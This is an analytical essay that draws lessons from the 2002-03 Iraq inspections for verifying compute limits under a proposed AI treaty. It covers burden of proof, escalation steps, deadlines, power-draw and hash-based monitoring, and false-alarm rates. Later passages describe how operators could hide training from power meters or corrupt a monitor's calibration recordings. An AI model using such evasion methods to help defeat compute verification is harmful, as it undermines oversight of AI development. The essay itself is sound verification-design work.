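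Nobody had seen the 6,500 bombs. Iraq might have kept them, but its air force's wartime records might also have been poor, or the officials who wrote the declaration might have guessed. Like the plutonium plant's "material unaccounted for", the 1,000 tonnes was the difference between two figures, but here nobody could estimate the error in either one.

Governments still had good reason to distrust Iraq. It had denied having a biological weapons programme until July 1995 and had disguised the main production plant as a civilian one. Inspectors left in December 1998, and Iraq kept them out for nearly four years.

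### What Resolution 1441 asked Iraq to prove

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, which declared that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations but gave it "a final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its weapons programmes. It also had to cooperate "immediately, unconditionally, and actively", so giving inspectors access would not be enough. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be "a further material breach".

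Putting this burden on Iraq was reasonable, because Iraq knew what it had built and who had disposed of it, it had lied before, and inspectors could not search a whole country. But the resolution left a state with no weapons and no records in a difficult position, since it could neither hand over the weapons nor prove that they were gone. A government convinced that Iraq was hiding something would see a truthful declaration that it had no weapons as incomplete.

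The words "material breach" mattered because of a 1990 resolution in which the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace. The 1991 ceasefire rested on Iraq's acceptance of disarmament. American and British lawyers argued that a material breach undid the ceasefire and revived the authority to use force, so by their reasoning, whoever could declare a breach could come close to declaring a war legal.

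The governments that voted for the resolution disagreed about who could report a violation and who could decide the response. The United Nations press release *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) records their statements. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said that the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force. He added that if the Council failed to act on a further violation, nothing in the resolution would stop a member state from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions. The British ambassador said that a breach would return to the Council "for discussion". France expected the Council to decide what to do, and Mexico said that force needed the Council's explicit prior authorisation. Russia and China held that only UNMOVIC and the IAEA could report a violation.

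The text didn't settle the dispute. One paragraph directs the chief inspectors to report any failure by Iraq to comply. Another provides that a further breach "will be reported to the Council for assessment", without specifying who would report it. "Assessment" might mean a decision or only a meeting. This vagueness helped produce a unanimous vote and let each government keep its own interpretation to use later.

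The British government ultimately relied on its own prime minister's judgement. Peter Goldsmith, the Attorney General, advised on 7 March 2003 that a second resolution would be the safest legal course. By mid-March he wanted confirmation that Iraq had committed further breaches, and Tony Blair gave it. John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, could not establish precisely what Blair had based this confirmation on.

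Britain, the United States and Spain had tried to get that second resolution. Their draft, reproduced by the Iraq Inquiry, provided that Iraq "will have failed" to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. A permanent member can normally use its veto to stop the Council from condemning a state, but under this draft a veto would have stopped the Council from clearing Iraq, and Iraq would have been held to have failed if the Council deadlocked. The sponsors abandoned the draft on 17 March because they could not get it passed. Anyone drafting an AI agreement would face the same choice between a certificate that continues until a body withdraws it and one that lapses unless the body renews it.

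### What inspectors found in sixteen weeks

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 and ended on 17 March 2003. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA another 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Of these sites, 115 were new to the inspectors. UNMOVIC asked to interview 54 scientists in private but managed to interview only 14.

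Blix divided cooperation into "process", such as giving access to buildings, and "substance", which meant handing over weapons to be destroyed or evidence that none were left. On 27 January he reported that Iraq was doing rather well on process and badly on substance. Its declaration of 7 December was about 12,000 pages long, but it mostly reprinted older documents and resolved none of the open questions. He said Iraq appeared not to have genuinely accepted disarmament, "not even today". The briefing gave Washington plenty to use in its case against Iraq.

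In his next briefing, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix (2003) cited the 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent as an example of unaccounted-for material. He warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but did not rule it out. Iraq had by then supplied the names of 83 people who, it said, had helped destroy chemical stocks in 1991. According to the United Nations (2003), Blix reported faster progress on 7 March and said that, even with an active Iraqi effort, verifying disarmament would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

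Inspectors did catch one clear violation, and the ordinary procedure for handling it worked. Iraq's own tests of the Al Samoud 2, a missile it had declared, showed a range of up to 183 km. A panel of outside experts agreed unanimously that the missile broke the 150 km limit, UNMOVIC ordered its destruction, and Iraq began crushing the missiles on 1 March. By the time the inspectors left, Iraq had destroyed 50 of the 75 it had deployed. Blix called this a "substantial measure of disarmament", according to the Iraq Inquiry.

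Iraq also tried to prove by digging that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 bombs built to carry germs. Excavations by UNSCOM and UNMOVIC accounted for 128 of them, and liquid from two tested positive for anthrax. These findings supported Iraq's claim, though 29 bombs remained unaccounted for.

*Unresolved Disarmament Issues*, dated 6 March, listed about 100 open questions in 29 groups. UNMOVIC wrote that, for the years since 1998, the "onus is clearly on Iraq" to give inspectors confidence in its declarations. It also wrote that inspections had so far detected no banned activity from those years, apart from the missile work. Both statements were true, and governments could quote either one.

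### The aluminium tubes and the Niger letters

The nuclear claims were easier to test because they concerned particular objects and documents. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were rotors for centrifuges that enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were bodies for 81 mm rockets.

The tubes' unusually tight tolerances had seemed to favour the CIA's explanation, since a cheap rocket hardly needs such precision. The IAEA traced the design through purchasing records, committee minutes, samples and interviews. Before 1987, Iraqi engineers had measured a few imported rockets to copy them. The copies performed badly, the project stalled, and successive committees kept changing the specification. This history explained the precision. Mohamed ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March, in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, that the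 tubes were not likely to have been for centrifuges and that Iraq would have struggled to convert them.

ElBaradei also reported that letters describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were "not authentic". The IAEA had compared their format, contents and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government. According to Washington Post reporting relayed by Democracy Now!, the forgers had used names and titles that did not match the people in office at the time. ElBaradei said that after 218 inspections the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

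### Powell's claims, item by item

Secretary of State Colin Powell made the American case to the Council on 5 February. In *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council*, Powell (2003) stressed that the Council had placed the burden on Iraq, "and not on the inspectors to find" what Iraq had hidden. He cited the 6,500 bombs and said that Washington had evidence that such weapons had existed, but no evidence from Iraq that they had been destroyed. That described the gap fairly, but elsewhere in the speech he asserted that Iraq had a stockpile.

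After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of more than a thousand people, searched the country with full access to sites, archives and prisoners. Its leader, Charles Duelfer, published the main report in 2004.

| Subject | Powell, 5 February 2003 | Inspectors, by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 100 to 500 tons of agent, as a conservative estimate | Eighteen undeclared empty warheads; about 1,000 tonnes unaccounted for | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991; a few old munitions survived; no later production |
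| Anthrax | Iraq could have made 25,000 litres and had accounted for none | Strong signs of more than the declared 8,500 litres; no stock found | No stock found; no direct evidence of military work after 1996 |
| Mobile germ factories | At least seven, described by eyewitnesses | None found | None found |
| Aluminium tubes | For centrifuges, in the view of most American experts | For rockets | For rockets |
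| Scud-type missiles | Up to a few dozen | None found; questions about old ones still open | No evidence that Iraq kept any after 1991 |
| Missiles above 150 km | Iraq was breaking the limit | Confirmed; destruction under way | Confirmed |

Powell was right about the missiles, which Iraq had declared and inspectors could measure, but wrong about the hidden stockpiles and factories. He left out the Niger claim, although President Bush had told Congress eight days earlier that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

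Duelfer concluded that Saddam wanted to end sanctions and meant to rebuild some of his weapons afterwards, though Saddam had no written plan for it. Some of the "unaccounted for" weapons did still exist, but nobody in Baghdad was keeping them as an arsenal. C. J. Chivers reported in the New York Times in 2014 that American and Iraqi troops had come across roughly 5,000 chemical munitions between 2004 and 2011. The munitions were left over from before 1991. Many were corroded, and some injured the soldiers who handled them.

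Even if Powell's evidence had been sound, it would have shown deceit more clearly than danger. *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat* (Cirincione, 2003) made this point on the day of the speech. The Congressional Research Service (2003) noted that by mid-March the Council's members seemed to agree that Iraq had not cooperated fully, but disagreed on whether that called for war or more inspections.

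Iraq had little chance to answer Powell. Aldouri (2003), in *Letter dated 19 February 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, complained that Powell had spoken for 90 minutes and that Iraq had received seven minutes to reply. Iraq's denials deserved suspicion, but a detailed reply would have given inspectors more claims to check.

### How the analysts went wrong

An American commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had reversed the burden of proof. They assumed that Iraq had the weapons and looked for evidence that it did not. When such evidence turned up, some took it as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding the weapons.

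The Council could reasonably place the burden of proof on Iraq, because it was defining Iraq's duties. But an analyst's job is to estimate what is true, so it is a mistake for an analyst to adopt the same rule.

UNMOVIC, for example, had received reports of mobile germ factories from several governments and found the descriptions "reasonably consistent", though it could not question the people behind them. The commission found that the American assessment rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. American intelligence had never properly interviewed him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled another of Powell's sources a fabricator, but the warning did not reach the people preparing the speech. The reports UNMOVIC received probably agreed at least partly because more than one of them came from Curveball.

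The story was also hard to disprove. UNMOVIC pointed out that the trucks need not have been on the road once inspectors arrived, and that Iraq could have taken them apart. If the story predicts that inspectors will find nothing, then finding nothing isn't evidence against it.

Analysts also thought satellite images showed tanker trucks for chemical decontamination and a surge of activity at ammunition depots. In his February briefing, Blix questioned one of these cases, saying that the two pictures Powell showed were taken weeks apart and that the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity". The commission later found that part of the apparent surge arose because the United States had begun photographing the depots more often. An AI inspectorate could make the same error if it installed more meters at a distrusted data centre and then reported that anomalies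 there had increased.

Robin Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence traced part of the problem to an earlier mistake. The agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and afterwards they leaned towards the worst case. Those worst-case estimates lost their caveats as they became accepted wisdom. Butler was surprised that nobody re-examined the intelligence in early 2003, when inspectors kept finding nothing. Chilcot's inquiry found a more basic failure, that Britain's intelligence chiefs and policymakers had never identified and examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any such weapons.

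The American commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But it had no mandate to examine how politicians used those judgements, and blaming the war on the analysts alone would understate the politicians' responsibility.

### Why an innocent government looked guilty

Lost records partly explain why an Iraq without weapons behaved for so long as though it had them, but fear explains more. Iraqi scientists told American investigators after the war that in 1991 they had poured anthrax into the ground near one of Saddam's palaces and had been too frightened to admit where. The government therefore could not have given inspectors a full account even if it had wanted to, because some of its own officials were hiding the facts from it.

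The best-known explanation is Iraq's fear of Iran. UNMOVIC quotes an Iraqi general who told UNSCOM that Iraq "had always been worried of an attack from Iran", and Iraqi officials saw the weapons as a way to counter it. A government that has relied on such weapons may not want its neighbour to know that they are gone. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that when he kept inspectors out, he had worried more about showing weakness to Iran than about America's reaction. Scholars call this deliberate ambiguity, meaning that a state leaves its rivals unsure whether it is armed.

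The theory may be too neat. Iraq repeatedly said in public that it had no banned weapons, which is odd if it wanted others to believe it had them. *Cheater's Dilemma*, a 2020 article by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argued from Iraqi records that the government was mostly trying, clumsily, to end the dispute. It had lied so much that each new admission exposed an old lie and invited more questions, and its officials did not reliably carry out orders to cooperate. Pride was also a factor. Saddam regarded inspections of his palaces as a humiliation, and Blix told the Council that Iraq dismissed serious questions as UNSCOM's "evil machinations".

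It is hard to say how much each motive mattered. Any of them could have kept a disarmed state from looking disarmed, and satellite photographs would not have revealed any of them.

### A model of war without proof

A war like this may not require mistaken analysts. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) presents a mathematical model in which rational governments sometimes attack rivals that are not arming. A strong state faces a weaker one that could build weapons and change the balance of power. If the strong state can always detect arming, peace holds, because the weaker state knows that arming would bring an attack. If it can't, the weaker state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The strong state knows this, so it may strike without conclusive evidence.

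In a simplified version of the argument, the strong state loses c by fighting a preventive war and L if the rival arms unnoticed. The rival loses k by trying to arm and gains G if it succeeds. If the strong state puts the probability of secret arming at p, it expects to lose p × L by waiting, so it does better to fight when p is greater than c/L.

Neither side can then settle on a fixed policy. If the rival never armed, the strong state would have no reason to attack, but if the strong state never attacked, the rival would arm. In the only stable outcome, the rival arms with probability c/L, which leaves the strong state indifferent between war and waiting. The strong state attacks with probability 1 − k/G, which leaves the rival indifferent about arming.

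With a war cost of 20 and a possible loss of 100, the rival arms 20% of the time, so four attacks in five hit a state that was not arming. If the cost of war falls to 5, the threat of attack deters the rival more often. It then arms only 5% of the time, and 19 attacks in 20 hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro also find, in their fuller model, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit states that are not arming.

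Inspections can break this pattern. Suppose inspectors detect secret arming with probability s, and detection always leads to an attack. Arming is then worthwhile only if (1 − s) × G is greater than k. If the rival would gain 100 (G) from arming and spend 30 (k) on it, inspections that catch more than 70% of attempts remove the incentive to arm, and the strong state no longer has a reason to attack on suspicion.

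Debs and Monteiro use the invasion of Iraq as their main example. It fits their model in some ways, since Washington expected an easy victory over a weak opponent and could not be sure that the opponent was disarmed. But the model assumes that governments judge probabilities sensibly, and the inquiries found that they did not. Powell also presented the weapons as fact rather than arguing for war despite doubt. And by March 2003 inspections were improving the chances of detection every week, which in the model should have made war less attractive.

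Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* considers states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and finds that models predict too many wars when they assume states foresee such shifts. A government that is unsure whether its rival is about to become stronger has less reason to risk war now.

### Did it take the threat of war to get inspectors in?

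Defenders of the American approach had a good argument that the inspections depended on the threat of force. Iraq had refused to admit UNMOVIC for nearly three years. The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam* records that Iraq agreed on 16 September 2002 to let inspectors return, while Washington was openly threatening force. Blix thought outside pressure might well explain the prompt access, and ElBaradei said the same of Iraq's better cooperation in February and March. Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, who opposed the war, gave the military build-up some of the credit. If the troops had withdrawn, Iraq might well have barred inspectors again.

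All this supports threatening force to get inspections, but not going to war while the inspections are producing results. A threat gives a state a reason to cooperate only if cooperation can prevent the attack. Powell (2003), in *Secretary Powell's Remarks at U.N. Security Council Meeting*, told the Council on 7 March that the question was whether Iraq had made a "fundamental, strategic and political decision" to disarm. Inspectors can't measure a decision the way they can measure a missile's range. Under that test, each concession could count as a trick to gain time, and Iraq could have done very little to pass.

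Governments could not keep the invasion force waiting in the desert indefinitely, so the invasion had its own timetable. The French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, objected that military plans should not set the calendar for inspections. He was right, but other countries were paying for the troops, and France had no proposal for keeping up the pressure on Iraq if the inspections took a year.

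Another reply is that the search in 2003, which found nothing, deserved less trust than its 731 inspections might suggest, because inspectors had been fooled before. The IAEA missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq before 1991, and Iraq hid its biological weapons from UNSCOM for four years. But inspectors did better in the 1990s than this reply implies. UNSCOM had "overwhelming" evidence of the biological programme by early 1995, before Hussein Kamal defected that August and Iraq released boxes of documents from his chicken farm. By December 1998 the IAEA had no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues, as the IAEA (2003) reminded the Council. Kamal also told UNSCOM in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, but governments mostly ignored this and cited his defection as proof that Iraq could hide things.

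The germ programme is also the best test of the phrase "unaccounted for is not the same as present", because in that case the gap did point to a hidden programme. In the mid-1990s UNSCOM learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth media, the nutrients used to breed bacteria. That was far more than its hospitals needed, and Iraq could not say where much of it had gone. UNSCOM had firm records of the purchases, Iraq's innocent explanation made no sense, and the inspectors used the gap to press for an admission. The claim in 2003 that bombs were missing, by contrast, came from a conflict between two unreliable papers about a war that had ended fifteen years earlier. Inspectors can use an unexplained gap to decide where to look next, but some gaps are much better leads than others.

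### Who must produce evidence, and how much is enough

Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof, which determines who must produce evidence, from the standard of proof, which determines how strong that evidence must be. Resolution 1441 put the burden on Iraq but set no standard for war, warning only of "serious consequences". Supporters of the invasion treated Iraq's failure to meet its burden as if it were also sufficient evidence for war.

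Looking back in June 2003, Blix said in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) that it had been Iraq's task to present the missing items or convincing evidence that they did not exist, and that otherwise the world could have no confidence that the old programmes were over. He also said that a missing account did not justify a jump "to the conclusion that something exists". These statements are consistent because a lack of confidence can justify keeping inspectors in place and sanctions in force, while destroying a stockpile requires some reason to think that there is one.

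Iraq's failure to prove that it had no hidden weapons was weak evidence that it had them, because guilty and innocent states would both usually fail such a test. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a government began by thinking it 70% likely that Iraq had hidden weapons. An armed Iraq would certainly have failed to prove that it had none, and a disarmed Iraq with burnt records and frightened officials would have failed, say, 85% of the time. The failure then raises the probability only to about 73%. If hundreds of surprise inspections together had a 40% chance of missing real weapons, their empty results lower it to about 52%. Other assumptions would give other figures.

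The same distinction would help the AI operator whose storage failure wiped three weeks of logs. The operator is the only party that could have kept the logs, so an agreement can fairly make it responsible for producing them. If it fails, inspectors could demand extra meters or closer monitoring, and the project might lose its certification. But neither the missing logs nor these consequences would show that anyone used the three weeks for a forbidden training run.

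A burden of proof is also fair only if the state can find out how to meet it. In 1999 the Council promised that Iraq's remaining tasks would be "clearly defined and precise", partly to protect Iraq from rivals who might keep asking for more. After each group of questions, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* listed what Iraq could do to answer them. UNMOVIC also accepted that some questions might never be resolved, and that long-term monitoring could make up for this. The paper was dated 6 March 2003, and the inspectors left Iraq twelve days later.

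## Steps for resolving an AI discrepancy

In early 2003 Iraq had a list of questions to answer, but the Security Council's members had never agreed on what should happen if some of the answers were inadequate. The negotiators of an AI agreement could settle this in advance, and Cankaya argues that they have to in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A record that fails a check doesn't show whether the operator cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the inspectors' software was faulty. Cheating becomes safer if operators can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every bug as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a series of increasingly revealing inquiries that ends by attributing the mismatch to error or malice,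 but leaves the details to others.

Baker and colleagues outline five responses in rising order of severity: clarification, focused investigation, more intrusive verification, precautionary pauses and partial penalties. They set no deadlines. Scher and colleagues set several in their draft treaty but say little about what inspectors should do with the time, so the two proposals complement each other fairly well.

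### What each step can settle

An honest operator needs only a few hours of staff time to answer a request for clarification, so inspectors can send one after every alarm, even though fewer than one alarm in a hundred was real in the earlier example of 200 data centres. Asking is enough to clear up mistakes that somebody can document, such as a forgotten cooling plant or a batch of chips away for repair. Baker and colleagues point to the standing commissions of experts that arms-control treaties have used for this work. A cheat can also answer questions, so inspectors should go further if the reply is late or if they can't check it against something the operator doesn't control.

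In a focused investigation, inspectors apply their usual methods to one site more intensively than they could at every site. They might rerun more of the declared jobs, interview more staff or test more chips. Suppose they pick random moments on random chips and check what each chip was doing. If hidden work took up 8% of the chips' time, 55 such spot checks would have a 99% chance of finding it at least once. If all 55 show genuine declared work, slow software becomes the more likely explanation for an 8% gap. An honest operator loses some engineers' time and some computing capacity. Baker and colleagues see a benefit in this loss because it gives operators a reason to keep good records.

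If the remaining gap is big enough for a forbidden training run, inspectors have grounds for more intrusive verification. A compliance test might normally reveal only a yes or a no. Inspectors could now ask for more detailed results, then have more of the operator's own employees check the declarations, and finally read the operator's code, which could show whether an unusual computing job was a training run or a weather simulation. But if the inspectors come from a rival country, an honest operator may permanently lose a trade secret.

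Research on power measurements gives some idea of how much extra access helps inspectors. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy that Nvidia's A100 chips use per operation. They found that an operator who arranges its work carefully could hide computing equal to at least 41% of a machine's theoretical peak capacity from a power meter. With extra access, such as the ability to rerun the declared work under the conditions they had observed, inspectors could reduce the hidden computing they were unable to rule out to 5.9% of that capacity at best. The invented data centre runs at 40% of its peak, so its unexplained 8% is only 3.2% of capacity. Even the strictest version of the method could not rule out hidden work of that size, so inspectors would also need records, interviews or network data.

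A precautionary pause assures inspectors that no violation is continuing on the declared chips, but it doesn't show what those chips did before the pause or what undeclared chips are doing now. Closing a centre of 50,000 chips also costs $2.4 million a day, excluding any loss of customers, at the H100 rental price of $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation. They reserve pauses for extreme cases and list them after intrusive verification, though the best order depends on the suspicion. A pause achieves little if the suspicious work has clearly ended, but if a forbidden run may still be going on, a two-day pause does less lasting harm than handing over source code.

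Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a stricter rule that applies even when nobody suspects a violation. If the inspectorate judges that it can't get sufficient assurance about some chips, the operator must power them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. This deals with operators who make verification impossible, but it is harsh on an honest operator with a faulty meter. The article sets no time limit and doesn't say whether inspectors who can't explain 8% of the work should have 8% of the chips powered off or all of them.

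The same article gives inspectors the gentler option of limiting the speed of the connections between chips. Training needs fast connections far more than answering queries does, so an operator that is only answering queries could carry on almost as before.

Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties to deter a party from splitting one significant violation into several ambiguous ones, though these penalties don't establish what happened. They would impose either part of the full penalty or all of it with some probability. If the full penalty for a hidden training run were a year without new chips, a 12% probability of guilt might mean six weeks. But in 88% of such cases the party would be innocent, and any government would find it hard to defend imposing sanctions by chance. Extra meters and slower connections make better partial penalties because they burden an honest party less and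 improve the evidence next time.

### Five days, ten days, twenty-four days

Under Article XI of the draft treaty, a government with a concern notifies the party it suspects. That party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days, though the draft doesn't say whether the 5 days start with the notice or the acknowledgement. If the reply doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining government can take it to the Executive Council and ask for a challenge inspection under Article X. Once the Council calls for one, the host country must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments must approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

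Scher and colleagues based their reply deadline on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows 10 days. They shortened it to five days because digital technology moves quickly, and they think even that may be too long.

The best-known comparison for access is the 2015 Iran deal. If the IAEA asked to see an undeclared site and Iran objected, the two had 14 days to agree on a solution. A commission of the deal's members then had 7 days to advise on one, and Iran had 3 days to carry it out, for a total of 24 days.

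The draft treaty's 24-hour limit is less strict than it looks beside the Iran deal's 24 days, because the two clocks start at different points. The Iran deal's clock started when inspectors asked for access, and Iran could not stop it alone. The draft's clock starts only after the Council agrees by consensus to call the inspection, and the Council has no deadline for deciding. A suspected party with an ally on the Council could therefore delay an inspection for months without breaking the 24-hour rule. The drafters would do better to start the clock when the inspection is requested.

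Inspectors may also struggle to use quick access well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as feasible now, but cites Brundage and colleagues' judgement that the most demanding level of AI auditing is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

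The more chips a cheat uses, the more it could do during each delay. The table shows how many training runs the hypothetical data centre could complete if each run used the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| Delay | Using the whole centre | Using 8% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours (acknowledgement, draft treaty) | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 days (clarification, draft treaty) | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 days (clarification, Chemical Weapons Convention) | 17 | 1.4 |
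| 24 days (access, Iran deal) | 41 | 3.3 |

A government that used a whole data centre for a forbidden run would finish before its acknowledgement was due, so no deadline for letters would stop it. Only on-site inspectors with the power to switch off the chips could. Deadlines are more useful against slow cheating. An operator that diverts 8% of its chips needs about a week for each run, so requiring a reply within five days, followed by prompt access, might interrupt it.

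### The 8% gap, day by day

The table below follows the unexplained 8% through the procedure twice, once where it has an innocent cause and once where nobody can establish one. The deadlines up to day 5 and the 24-hour access rule come from the draft treaty. The other times are invented.

| Day | Step | The cause is innocent | Nobody can establish the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The monthly accounts show the gap, and a rival government complains | The operator looks for the cause | The operator looks for the cause |
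| 1.5 | Acknowledgement due | The operator stops deleting records | The operator stops deleting records |
| 5 | Clarification due | The operator blames a software update that slowed its chips | The operator reports that a storage fault destroyed 58 hours of records |
| 5–12 | Focused investigation | All 55 spot checks match the records, and reruns take as long as the original jobs | Four of 55 spot checks fall in the missing hours, and the power readings resemble training for 20 of those hours |
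| 12 | Review | Inspectors correct their efficiency figure and close the case | Inspectors ask for more access |
| 12–15 | Precautionary pause | | The centre stops while inspectors install a second store for its records |
| 12–26 | More intrusive verification | | Inspectors read code and interview staff, who say the 20 hours were a scientific simulation |
| 26–27 | Challenge inspection | | The Council agrees at once, and inspectors find only office servers in an undeclared building nearby |
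| 30 | Partial penalty | | Inspectors slow the connections between chips for six months |

When the discrepancy has an innocent cause, the reruns provide most of the evidence for it. If the updated software really is slow, the same jobs will take just as long on the same chips. If they finish sooner, the chips had time for something else. The operator might originally have used a faster program that gives the same answers, so inspectors also need proof of which program ran. The inquiry inconveniences the operator for a week, and no outsider has to read its code.

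The other case is harder because the missing 58 hours are 8% of the month, enough for four runs at the treaty limit if every chip took part. The inspectors' own power meter kept recording, which helps a little. During training, chips calculate together and then draw less power while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for following this rhythm even as it drifts. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the operator did not try to hide them. But other work with a similar cycle can also trigger a detection. A scientific simulation could have produced the 20 suspicious hours, and the storage fault destroyed the records that would have shown whether one did.

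After day 12 the inquiry costs much more and yields little new information. The three-day pause costs about $7 million and provides no information about the 58 hours, though it ensures that the next fault won't leave a similar gap. The visit to the neighbouring building turns up no chips, but a trained model is a file that somebody could have copied anywhere.

Cankaya asks for a procedure that always ends in a finding of error or malice, but this case ends in neither. An agreement should therefore allow inspectors to close a case as unexplained, with consequences the parties set in advance, such as extra monitoring for a fixed period and a note on file. Otherwise, inspectors who have run out of steps would have to clear the operator or accuse it without good evidence for either. Whether the project keeps its certification is a separate decision.

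### Would the evidence survive the wait?

Delay matters more with computation than with uranium. Inspectors found uranium particles in Iran well over a decade after the old programme had ended. A chip keeps no trace of the work it did last month, and its working memory is lost when the power goes off. To learn about past computing, inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on the operator's records.

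Baker and colleagues estimate that storing this usage data adds around 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model. The main obstacle is privacy, since the data may include medical questions or classified documents, and some AI companies promise certain customers that they will store nothing. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a short storage period, perhaps only days, especially where inspectors have found no discrepancy.

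That would not work with monthly accounts. If operators delete usage records after a week, more than three-quarters of the month's records will be gone before the accounts show a gap. The parties could close the accounts every few days, although Baker and colleagues reckon that checking several times as often costs roughly that many times as much. Or operators could keep each month's records until inspectors have cleared that month. In either case, the ban on deleting logs during an inquiry should take effect automatically at the first anomaly, and inspectors should copy the chips' memory before any pause.

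Records are no use if the operator can rewrite them, so Cankaya proposes devices on the data centre's network cables that compute a hash of the passing traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Months later, the inspectors can choose fingerprints at random and demand the matching data, which computers inside the operator's building then examine. Inspectors could also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat would have to fool tests that don't exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work on verification likewise recommends logging what chips do and rerunning a share of it on hardware that both sides trust.

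In Cankaya's scheme, an operator that can't produce the data for a fingerprint fails the check outright. The operator with the storage fault would fail for all 58 hours, even if the fault was genuine. That is fair as long as the failure counts only as a procedural breach.

### Alarms that need no accuser

Under Article XI of the draft treaty, the process starts when one government complains about another. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari see this as a weakness in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a post that Uppsala University published in June 2026. Drawing on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, they argue that formal challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator, because no state is willing to make the accusation. They propose a worldwide network that would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual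 computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

Electricity companies already do something similar. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, reports that Sacramento's utility listed every customer with an average load above 3.8 kilowatts and passed the names to police looking for hidden loads, without needing tips from neighbours. An undeclared group of 16 H100 chips would draw about 26 kilowatts with its cooling, day and night, which Parshall thinks would stand out unless the owner hid it behind the meter of a much larger business. Inspectors in the United States might need to make around 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as the country's workplace-safety inspectors make, to find at least one well-hidden site in a secret network. Domestic authorities would have to make nearly all of these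 visits, since the draft treaty allows only 20 challenge inspections.

False alarms are a problem for automatic triggers. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor to recognise the permitted work on one chip and flag anything else. In a test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on all 50,000 chips of the invented data centre would raise about 136,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and inspectors would combine readings from many chips, but they would still need to achieve a far lower rate.

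A meter for the whole site does better. The rhythm detector would raise about three false alarms a day at each site if it were used on successive five-minute readings. When Kimpson and colleagues judged a full day of readings together, they cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and still caught at least 87% of runs that used the strongest disguise they found. Across 200 data centres, that would still mean 73 false alarms a year. If two countries had 100 centres each, each country would face about 36, nearly twice the draft treaty's cap on challenge inspections. Investigating these alarms also takes expertise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

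Operators could also manipulate the triggers. Kimpson's monitor learns from recordings of permitted work, and an operator might secretly run some training while inspectors are recording. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. The monitor raised no alarms during permitted work, so nothing seemed wrong. Kimpson recommends regularly testing monitors with known training runs, but ordinary training still set off the alarm in this case, so test runs would reveal the problem only if they were as well disguised as a real violator's.

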